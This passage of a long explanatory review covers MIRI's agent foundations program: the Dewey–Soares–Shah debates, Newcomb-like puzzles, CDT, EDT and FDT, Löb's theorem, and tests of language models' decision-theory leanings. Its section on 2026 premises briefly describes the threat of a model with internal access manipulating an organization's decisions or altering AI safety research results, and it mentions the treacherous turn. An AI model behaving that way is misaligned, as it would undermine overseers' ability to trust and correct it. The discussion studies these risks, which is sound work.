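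Dewey did expect something like it. He argued that if ignorance of the foundations exposes people to many unforeseen problems, some will probably show up in earlier and weaker systems. Researchers who care about alignment could then see what theory they were missing. He granted that some failures would give no early warning, in particular what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, which appears only once a system is capable enough.

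Soares's reply narrowed the disagreement. He thought that even with a serious flaw in the design, a safety-conscious team was more likely to fail in one of two other ways than to cause a catastrophe. It might not manage to build a very capable system, or it might build one, easily see that it was misaligned, and be unable to work out a fix in a reasonable time. On this account, testing often reveals the problem, and theory is needed to fix it. This is easier to defend than the claim that testing would miss the problem, but it also means that a careful team may get a warning and be able to stop.

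### Whether theory can arrive in time

Soares was fairly confident that people can build theories before they have the technology to use them. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved very useful once computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov formalized probability after mathematicians and philosophers had been reasoning themselves into paradoxes about it for hundreds of years. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, Soares also recalled saying that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of MIRI's main open problems within five years. Garrabrant then quickly developed logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two of them and maybe a third.

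These examples show that such work can succeed. They are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because Soares picked them for their success. They are also weak evidence of how long it takes, though the history of probability suggests that it can take centuries. Unlike MIRI, Turing, Church and Kolmogorov were not trying to finish before someone else built a dangerous machine.

Dewey gave roughly a 25% chance that agent foundations would apply to advanced AI systems. He gave about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned systems if the research matured and hardly anyone did other alignment work. Since other people were doing such work, he lowered this to about 10%, the figure he thought relevant to funding. These were tentative guesses, and he expected some of his reasoning to be mistaken.

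His main reason was that he knew of no case where someone had used a complete formal description of an ideal reasoner to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest candidate was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run, but he could report only that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring. Soares answered that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and he thought a better precedent was Bayesian probability, which machine learning researchers use to justify and understand their methods even though their programs are not perfect Bayesian reasoners.

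Dewey also noted that few AI researchers had become advocates of agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested the work had little potential to reduce the danger. He didn't treat such opinions as decisive. MIRI's decision theory had few advocates among professional philosophers either, yet he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, because a handful who had examined it seriously thought so. He knew of no similar endorsements of the research as a contribution to AI. He still favored funding enough of it to find out whether he was wrong, and thought MIRI was about the right size for that.

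Shah made two claims that would weaken the case even if the theory succeeded. First, he argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction do little to explain AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game *Dota 2*, and he expected agent foundations to do no better with the first powerful AI systems. Second, he expected those systems to be only moderately more capable than people, in which case researchers could align them with ordinary machine learning methods and use them to help finish the theory before anyone built something much stronger. He found it plausible that aligning a system far beyond human ability would take the kind of understanding MIRI was looking for, but also plausible that it would not.

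One reply to Shah was that probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory had a lot to do with how people learned to build systems like AlphaGo, so a successful theory of agency might be just as useful later. Shah accepted that this would prove him wrong, but said it would surprise him if powerful AI arrived soon.

His hope of getting help from early systems resembles what Karnofsky had said in 2013. According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky thought people could best solve many of the hardest problems later, with more advanced AI as a tool. Yudkowsky objected that there might be no time left by then. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with these problems. If a system is good enough to finish the theory of alignment, people already have to trust it on the subject where they can least check its work.

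### The premises in 2026

The claim that people could build very capable systems without a theory of agency has held up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's most capable system as a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. It reports that the model is better at coding and has new ability in mathematics and science. Developers got this far by training networks, without settling what optimization or a counterfactual is. Soares allowed for this, so the success of training does not refute his argument.

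In 2013, the critics Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a system that answers questions on any subject was fairly plausible, while Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to build. Language models now answer such questions, so the critics were mostly right. But developers have also turned these models into agents that act in the world, so even if a system that only gives answers is safe, most of the safety problem remains.

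People still disagree about whether trained systems can be aimed well enough. The best evidence that they can comes from developers' assessments of their recent models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and repeated the company's assessment that the more capable Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. The summary of the company's report on Fable 5 had called the risk "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it in June to match the "very low" in the body. If these assessments are right, they count against Taylor's expectation that opaque reasoning will come with something like a random goal.

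These ratings are one company's judgments of its own products, however, and a low risk rating can reflect a system's limited abilities as well as its aims. Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, considers how a model with powerful access inside an organization could use that access to manipulate the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Anthropic already used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for producing data, so this concern is a present-day form of Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky. Researchers who follow Shah's plan would have to rule out such tampering before relying on what their AI systems told them about alignment.

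The claim that theory can be ready in time now looks like the weakest of the five. MIRI turned toward policy and public outreach in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). A reader who welcomed the change agreed that nobody was likely to solve the technical problems fast enough at the current pace of AI progress.

### Newcomb-like questions for language models

To partly test Shah's claim that decision theory won't explain trained systems, researchers can put Newcomb-like problems to language models and compare the answers with what the theories recommend. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues did this with a set of questions called DTBench. Some of its questions test capability by asking what an agent that follows EDT or CDT would do in a given case, and others test attitude by asking what the model itself would do. Models that did better on the capability questions also tended to favor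 EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

In a 2026 follow-up, members of the DTBench group found a correlation of 0.8 between capability and a preference against CDT across all models. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. One possible explanation is that all models lean toward EDT and the more capable ones just express that leaning more reliably. But general capability still predicted a model's attitude to a scenario after the researchers controlled for how well the model understood it, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

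They don't know what causes the trend. Better reasoners may come to see something wrong with CDT, but readers of the follow-up suggested that the models might have picked up the view from LessWrong or from text influenced by it. The answers also depend on wording. One reader reported that Claude Fable takes both boxes by default but one box when told to ignore what philosophers generally think.

The questions mostly don't separate EDT from the theories MIRI favored. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about the model, Cooper, one of the researchers involved, reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She set aside 16 where an answer might reflect something other than the model's decision theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered no every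 time, which counts as the CDT answer but could have many other explanations. On 13 of the 17 remaining questions, EDT and FDT agree, so departing from EDT brought the model no closer to FDT. Only two separated ordinary EDT from both FDT and an updateless version of EDT.

Kundu and colleagues tested behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets $5 while the other player gets nothing. Someone who follows CDT defects, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Someone who follows EDT cares how similar the players are. Let *x* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice because the two think alike, and suppose the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*x* dollars and defecting $1, so EDT recommends cooperating if *x* is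 above one third. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice when the two don't think alike, defecting is worth 5 − 4*x* dollars, and *x* must exceed five sevenths, or about 71%.

The experimenters gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each step. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models differed:

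| Models | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to all answers, reaching all at a similarity of 60% to 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of answers at a similarity of 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

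The individual percentages are rough because there were only ten answers per step, but the difference between the six models in the top row and GPT 5.4 mini is far too large to be chance. The models' written reasoning fits the pattern. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as CDT does. Other models treated the score as the probability of a matching choice and calculated expected values much like those above. Kundu and colleagues had another language model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The idea that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The models that cooperated seem to have done so largely because they expected to gain.

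Decision theory describes much of what these models do, more than Shah's remarks about AlphaGo might suggest. But some of the results don't fit any of the theories well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the experimenters said only that a score existed and was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. No one could have predicted from decision theory that GPT 5.4 mini would reason like a causal theorist and Gemini would not. That depended on training, and the reasoning it produced is still mostly what Taylor called subsystem reasoning.

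## Why Newcomb-like puzzles were taken as signs of confusion about agency

MIRI needed a further reason, beyond the argument that concepts must come before engineering, to look for those concepts by studying predictors and boxes. Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, gave that reason on its behalf in *Comment on decision theory*. He wrote that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination were "holes or anomalies in our current best understanding" of good reasoning, and not to make sure that advanced AI systems would be "decision-theoretic".

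Bensinger compared counterfactual reasoning with reasoning about probability. With enough trial and error, people might build a machine that reasons well about probabilities without having any theory of probability, just as evolution produced humans who can. But the builders would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising, predict how a design would behave, or trace a fault to its cause. He thought that people who built advanced AI without understanding counterfactual reasoning would be in the same position. In his view, they didn't need to program a decision theory into the system. He later said it would be fine for good reasoning to arise without anyone spelling it out, as long as the designers could still see the properties that matter for alignment and the system ended up safe.

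### The three anomalies

Counterfactuals are the most basic of the three, because each of the rival decision theories is a different interpretation of them. Abram Demski thought the problem of specifying good counterfactuals more or less contained every other problem in decision theory.

Blackmail shows why updatelessness, the idea that gives UDT its name, can benefit an agent even though it sounds like ignoring evidence. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, the agent can stop it only by paying $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay, because by then they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, and this makes them good targets.

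The blackmailer rarely targets an agent known to refuse. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, she wrongly expects such an agent to pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that an agent with a policy of paying always loses. If she makes this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, paying is the better policy. Below that rate, CDT and EDT agents would want to commit in advance to refusing, yet they pay when the demand arrives, even though their preferences haven't changed and they had already allowed for the demand.

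Coordination is the problem of how agents that can reason about each other reach good outcomes together. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players are programs that can simulate shorter versions of the game before they play. Each can learn how the other tends to respond, so a single game becomes rather like a repeated one. Repetition makes cooperation possible because players can punish defection, but it also makes many bad outcomes stable, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

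In Demski's example, each player suspects that the other will cooperate 1% of the time as long as both do so, and will otherwise always defect. If both follow this strategy, each gets about $1.01 on average. A player who deviates can expect only $1, so neither does, although full cooperation would have given them $2 each. Demski knew of theoretical devices that ruled out such outcomes, but one required every player to have access to the same idealized oracle, and a more realistic version left players open to exploitation.

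### The function that an agent maximizes

Bensinger also quotes a more mathematical explanation by Soares, who suggested viewing the whole AI problem as a search for an input that makes the output of a function large:

$$f : \mathbb{Q} \to \mathbb{R}$$

The function's input is the AI system's next action, encoded as a number. Its output measures how good the universe is if the AI system takes that action. Since no system could calculate this exactly, Soares wanted a theory of logical uncertainty to guide the search. He also wanted a theory of decisions because the phrase "if the AI system takes that action" does not yet define a single function.

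The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and both are deterministic programs in identical situations. CDT holds the copy's choice fixed. If *p* is the chance that the copy cooperates, the function it maximizes has the values

$$f(\text{cooperate}) = 2p, \qquad f(\text{defect}) = 2p + 1$$

and defecting is better whatever *p* is. An agent that expects the copy to do whatever it does maximizes a different function, for which

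$$f(\text{cooperate}) = 2, \qquad f(\text{defect}) = 1$$

Both agents want money, and each finds the true maximum of its function, so a faster computer or a better search would not change either choice. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of forming counterfactuals its "optimization target". On their account, a system with exactly the right preferences could still make bad decisions.

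### A copy, a termite letter and an appointment with Death

The CDT agent defects against its copy, the copy defects too, and each leaves with $1 when they could have had $2. The agent made this choice by considering cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, although it knew that this could not happen. Many decision theorists hold that defecting is rational even here. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the role of the predictor. The copy does not have to be perfect, since players who are similar enough also end up richer if they cooperate.

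EDT handles this case well but fails in one called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true.) An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An infallible and honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He then sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these holds:

- There are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
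- There are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how likely the termites are, so suppose the chance is 1%. There are four possible cases:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 |

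The policy of paying loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while the policy of refusing loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying therefore costs $990 more on average, and it never saves a house. But an EDT agent who has received the letter considers what each act would be evidence of. If she pays, that means there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, whereas refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, and anyone who can predict her this well can take her money repeatedly by setting up situations in which paying is evidence of good news.

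CDT correctly refuses to pay, but its reasoning is odd. Suppose a CDT agent receives the letter, refuses and finds termites. He would say that if he had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still have been there. But then the letter would have been false, and he knows that the predictor never errs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT preserves too many connections between an act and the rest of the world, and CDT preserves too few.

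MIRI's harshest case against causal decision theory (CDT) is a version of an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death predicts perfectly where the man will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent who expects to stay concludes that he should flee, and once he expects to flee, he concludes that he should stay. If someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict, he turns it down, even though he believes that he will certainly die without it and has an even chance of living with it. He does so because he treats Death's whereabouts as independent of his choice when he weighs his options, and so calculates that he has at least an even chance without the coin. This is better evidence of a fault in CDT than two-boxers ending up poorer, because the agent's choice conflicts with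 his own beliefs about whether he will live.

### What a program would do if it did something else

A better rule about which connections to keep might fix all these cases, but it would also have to address a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein raise. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, it has to consider a world in which a deterministic process does something it does not actually do.

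Someone on LessWrong suggested to Demski that this was easy, because an agent that doesn't know the exact state of its own brain can list the possible states, work out what each leads to, and count. Demski replied with the example of an agent made of computer code that must turn left or right, and wants to get to a grocery store on the right.

1. The program is deterministic, and in this situation it outputs "left".
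2. Suppose that it has proved this about itself before it chooses.
3. It now considers going right. Since its code outputs "left", the cases in which it goes right anyway are mostly ones where the hardware has failed.
4. A hardware failure might do enough damage to outweigh the groceries, so going right looks worse than going left.
5. The program turns left.

So if the program can prove that it will turn left, it will turn left. The program can follow the same argument about itself, and so prove that if "I turn left" is provable, then it is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can prove this kind of conditional only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The program can therefore prove that it turns left, even though nobody has given it such a proof.

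Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then I turn left", and suppose that *L* is provable. The system can then also prove that *L* is provable, and by combining the two it can prove "I turn left". By the argument about hardware, the program then does turn left. So if *L* is provable, the program turns left. This is what *L* states, so the system has now proved *L*. It can go on to prove that the program turns left, and this proof causes the program to turn left and miss the store.

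Demski noted that the story works only if the program is surer of its own output than of its hardware. Even without a proof, a strong expectation can have the same effect. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent believes it almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck and that it would need the check-up, for a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, which confirms its belief.

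Replacing probabilities with proofs doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. The procedure recommends the first policy for which it finds a proof. Suppose the policies High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the procedure to evaluate a program that always outputs Low. One can prove that this program does not output Medium. In standard logic a false assumption implies anything, so one can also prove that if the program outputs Medium, the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may then recommend Medium, even though High is better.

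The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, because if it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, which is a contradiction. But Soares and Fallenstein still asked how complex a program must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is one. Asking what something's best choice would be assumes that it has options, and they had no account of what gives a program options that a rock lacks.

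A comment under the post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points out that it is also unclear what such counterfactuals are about. An agent that pays up in counterfactual mugging can think of the other coin outcome as another possible world, but there is no such obvious picture of a world where a piece of arithmetic has a different answer.

MIRI's researchers did not all rely on the same puzzles. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a discussion with Open Philanthropy staff, Demski said that cases where EDT differs from causal reasoning are harder to find than people realize. He thought the two agree even in the smoking lesion problem. To distinguish them properly, he used Troll Bridge, a problem in which an agent stays off a bridge it could have crossed safely because of an argument that uses Löb's theorem.

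### Agents inside the world

Demski and Scott Garrabrant, first author on the logical induction paper, treat these difficulties as part of a larger subject they call embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world and must reason about itself. They contrast this with playing a video game, where the player is outside the game. The game turns each sequence of button presses into a result, so the player has something very like Soares's function and only needs to search it. An agent in the real world has no such function. Because it is part of the world, working out what would happen if it chose differently includes working out what it would take for it to choose differently.

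Embedded agency is also a problem for the causal graphs that CDT uses. These graphs represent the agent's act as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in a real computer, the act comes from many transistors that can break or overheat. Some choices take more computation than others, so deliberation itself has physical effects. If a program spreads itself across several machines, it is hard to say where the agent ends and its environment begins.

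In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant gave a reason close to Bensinger's for studying such problems. They thought that people had the wrong basic concepts of agency, because the usual ones don't carry over well to agents inside the world. They wrote that it would be bad if developers were still relying on these concepts when they built very powerful systems. They weren't trying to link each puzzle to a particular way that an AI system might fail.

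### Reflective stability

One might hope that a capable enough system would notice and repair the faults in its decision theory. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it, and can rewrite its own code, would choose to keep following it. CDT is not reflectively stable. Suppose a CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If it does nothing, both will defect and it will get $1. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate with the copy, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate, and the agent will get $2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes a better result.

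However, if the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, the change doesn't affect the copy, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would adopt a hybrid rule, which others have nicknamed "son of CDT", rather than FDT or UDT. An agent with this rule takes account of copies and predictions made from its code after the rewrite, but still treats earlier ones as independent of what it does.

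Soares and Fallenstein use a case called retro blackmail to show how causal decision theory (CDT) can lead an agent to reject an improvement to itself. A researcher has the agent's original code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident of being paid. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. If its original code would lead it to do so, she would see that and leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent reasons that she bases her prediction on the old code, so nothing it does now can change that prediction. If it is sure that the virus is coming, it would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

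Bensinger found the hybrid rule hard to take seriously as an account of good reasoning. He imagined a group of people who would all benefit if enough of them voted, one of whom adopts the rule on her 20th birthday. She coordinates with the others insofar as they think alike because of later events, but not insofar as they think alike because they grew up together. No principle supports this distinction, which is left over from starting with CDT.

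These results count against leaving the choice of decision theory to the system, but Paul Christiano thought there was another way to avoid choosing now. He pictured an AI that might begin with the wrong decision theory but defers to people, who can correct it later. He saw some merit in the objection that strange problems, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences, might do harm in the meantime. But he thought people might handle such problems about as badly as the AI would, so he considered them separate from AI alignment and less urgent. Soares and Fallenstein had discussed a similar plan, in which the system works out which decision theory people would have wanted. They warned that people would already have to trust the system to make that decision well.

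### Whether the answers are wrong

MIRI's reading of the puzzles assumes that CDT and EDT give the wrong answers. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, denies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that CDT gets them wrong. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He thought it made a significant point and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

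Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never be in such a situation again. He thinks this person should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but this person is already facing it. Schwarz admits that his judgment proves little, since Yudkowsky and Soares judge the case the opposite way and neither side can argue from neutral premises.

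He also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the demand, those who pay come out ahead. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the demands they never receive. Even then, he argues, they sometimes do worse. In one case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist. So FDT tells him to have children and be miserable, while people who follow CDT have no children and live better.

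Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory led it to do so. By this standard, a predictor may fill boxes according to the agent's choices, but not pay a bonus to followers of EDT. They had no exact definition of fairness, however. A game that punishes anyone who acts like a certain FDT agent meets the standard, because its outcome depends only on behavior, yet it is plainly unfair to that agent.

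Schwarz instead changes what agents want. People who care about their copy's prison sentence as much as their own will cooperate with the copy, and people with enough pride will refuse to pay blackmailers, even if they follow CDT. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also keeps standard decision theory, but treats the odd recommendations as a matter of cooperating with one's past self. It argues that this yields the same advice in a form that people find much less absurd. If either approach works, blackmail and copies are weaker evidence that people misunderstand decisions. Neither helps Demski's program find the grocery store, because the program's problem comes from how it imagines turning right, and it has no past promise to keep.

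Schwarz partly agrees with MIRI on that problem. FDT asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and he writes that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT worked this way, taking both boxes would lead to an empty box, a full box and a box containing a round square.

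Schwarz takes this as a reason to avoid such suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents exist. This works for people, who don't know exactly how they will decide. It is less useful for a program that has read its own code and worked out its output, since the program then knows which kind of agent it is. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a deterministic agent following CDT is in a similar position, because it too has to imagine an act it cannot take.

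### Right acts and good designs

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to FDT with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free. A predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent learns that there is a bomb in the left-hand box. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box, because agents who would do so almost never find a bomb there, and they save $100. MacAskill thought it was plainly wrong to choose certain death over a small fee.

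Demski compared the agent's complaint to that of a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and lost. Paying the $100 would be the better policy only for agents who valued their lives at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Whether this answers MacAskill depends on whether a decision theory should judge the policy or the act. MacAskill suspected that FDT's defenders were often asking which procedure is best to have, while CDT and EDT are theories about which acts are right.

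In a discussion with Bensinger, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel developed this distinction between CDT as a claim about which acts are rational and CDT as a procedure for making decisions. The claim is that an act is rational only if it has the best expected effects. Someone could build the procedure into a machine, but people who accept the claim needn't want to, because building a machine is also an act. If a machine that takes one box would earn more, then the rational act under the claim is to build that machine. Garfinkel had some sympathy with CDT, but neither he nor the few other supporters he knew would have built an AI that always followed it.

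On this view, it is not a serious problem for CDT that it recommends that agents rewrite themselves. Many philosophers think that utilitarianism can be true even if people who try to calculate the best act do worse by utilitarian standards. Garfinkel gave more weight to the principle that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. FDT violates this principle in Bomb. He also doubted that learning which acts are rational would reveal much about how decision-making works.

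Bensinger replied that a good decision is the same thing in a brain and in a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He also thought that CDT's advocates lost what made their theory attractive once they recommended that agents rewrite themselves, because the rewritten agents break the rule against making things worse, and the advocates are left with a hybrid rule that has no principle behind it. He said that MIRI did care about which acts are right, and that people had often discovered what a theory implied by trying to write an algorithm for it. Above all, he took the strange behavior that CDT and EDT recommend as a sign that people had misunderstood something basic.

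They did not settle which principle matters more, and Garfinkel thought it might come down to intuition. He also became less sure that the rival theories would agree about how to design AI, since designs might differ where agents cooperate without affecting each other. His distinction still weakens MIRI's case. If a philosopher who takes both boxes and an engineer who builds a one-boxing machine are answering different questions, their disagreement is not a sign that either is confused. But the distinction does not affect the left-or-right example. Whatever makes an act rational, someone who builds a machine that compares its options has to decide how it should model the outcome of an option it will not take.

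### Where Newcomb-like situations occur

Another critic, commenting on Bensinger's post, argued that the idea of a decision is useful because the world normally doesn't react to the details of how people choose. In these cases it does, so the critic thought one should drop the idea and work out mathematically which algorithm does best in which surroundings. A designer can do this for a program whose surroundings are known. But a program that has to choose in circumstances its designer did not foresee still needs some way to compare its options.

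The critic's proposal would also be harmful if such situations were common, and Soares argued that they are the norm among people. People's faces, voices and habits reveal how they are likely to act, and others respond to what they see. When Soares worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it to each one differently, depending on how he expected that person to decide.

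He used a job interview as a simple model. A candidate who seems confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether he then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy doesn't get it, and if he acts boldly he is laughed at, which is worth −$10. People who know they will be timid seem shy, and people who know they will be bold seem confident. If a candidate treats the first impression as fixed, acting timidly is never worse and might save him $10. But candidates who reason this way seem shy and don't get the job.

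A reader objected that the interview might be more like the smoking lesion. Perhaps a candidate seems shy because he minds being laughed at, and deciding to be bold wouldn't change that. Soares accepted a related point and amended his definition to require that others would have seen something different if the person had been going to act differently, since a correlation between what they see and what the person does is not enough.

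In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that most everyday examples fail because of what philosophers call the tickle defense. People can usually feel their own inclinations. A candidate who already knows how nervous he is learns nothing more about the impression he has made by then acting boldly. So even EDT would treat the first impression as settled, and the case would no longer be Newcomb-like.

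The objection is strong for people, who are only roughly predictable and often know their own moods, but it is weaker for software. An exact copy of a program that receives the same inputs will make the same choice, and the program's knowledge of its own inclinations does not change that. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. They added that programmers who act on their predictions of what a system will do are likely to put it in such situations.

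## The comparison with rockets and Newtonian mechanics

Bensinger argued directly for studying Newcomb-like puzzles, and Yudkowsky gave much the same reasons through fiction in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world where people fly airplanes and talk about reaching the Moon, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One speaker, Beth, works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as Yudkowsky's institute. The other, Alfonso, has read about her research and can't see the point of it.

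The newspapers in this world worry that spaceplanes will attack cities or that evil spirits will take them over. Beth worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, whoever launches it. So she and her colleagues study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, and how to add up large numbers of tiny vectors. Alfonso keeps mistaking this for design advice, and objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon and that no pilot will run short of tiny vectors. Beth replies each time that he is drawing "much too straight a line" from the mathematics to future rockets. She studies these problems because people are confused about trajectories and she wants to become less so.

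Beth and Alfonso don't reach agreement. Beth asks Alfonso to sketch the path that even a simplified version of his rocket would take, and he says only that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She tells him that a proposal that merely seems like it might work has roughly a 0% chance of working. If people understand a proposal so well that it seems certain to work in good conditions, she might give it an 85% chance.

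### What the parts stand for

Most of the dialogue translates easily:

| In the dialogue | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Spaceplanes, as airplane engineers imagine them | Very capable AI, as an extension of present machine learning |
| Evil spirits that possess spaceplanes | Robots that turn evil |
| "Tiling positions": a cannonball that keeps returning to its starting point | "Tiling agents": agents that build successors they can trust |
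| "Logical undiscreteness": getting from a changing acceleration to a position | Logical uncertainty |
| An ideal cannon on a round Earth with no air | An idealized agent, such as one with unlimited computing power |
| Steering fins | Correcting an AI system's course as it goes |

The tiling problem in AI comes from Löb's theorem, which also explains why Demski's program missed the grocery store. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. The successor will act on what it proves, so the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem generally prevents the agent from showing this. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor then has to build one with a still weaker system. MIRI wanted a design that could repeat itself without the system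 getting weaker each time, like the pattern on a tiled floor.

A reader who reviewed the dialogue in 2020 found this match loose and decided that the shared word was mostly a pun. Understanding any curved path would help a rocket builder, whether or not the path closes on itself, but an agent that builds successors needs something to stay the same from one to the next.

Logical undiscreteness is a closer match. Beth's colleagues often needed to turn accelerations into positions, but their mathematics broke down whenever a rocket stopped moving in straight lines. Integral calculus solves their problem. MIRI's researchers similarly needed a theory of logical uncertainty, because an agent can't weigh its options without estimating facts it hasn't had time to work out. They already had logical induction when the dialogue appeared, but Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm impractical,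 whereas people can use calculus to compute an actual orbit.

No part of the dialogue stands for decision theory. The closest thing to Newcomb's problem is Beth's question about why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. She doesn't expect it to fall, but she asks because people who can't explain this don't know enough to plan a journey through space. One reader said the dialogue had finally made clear that MIRI studied decision theory to find where basic theory was missing, not to prevent particular failures. But the dialogue doesn't show that Newcomb's problem is one of those places. Readers know from school physics that the cannonball was the right thing to study, but Beth doesn't, and she admits that her problem may turn out not to matter.

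### Newton's cannonball

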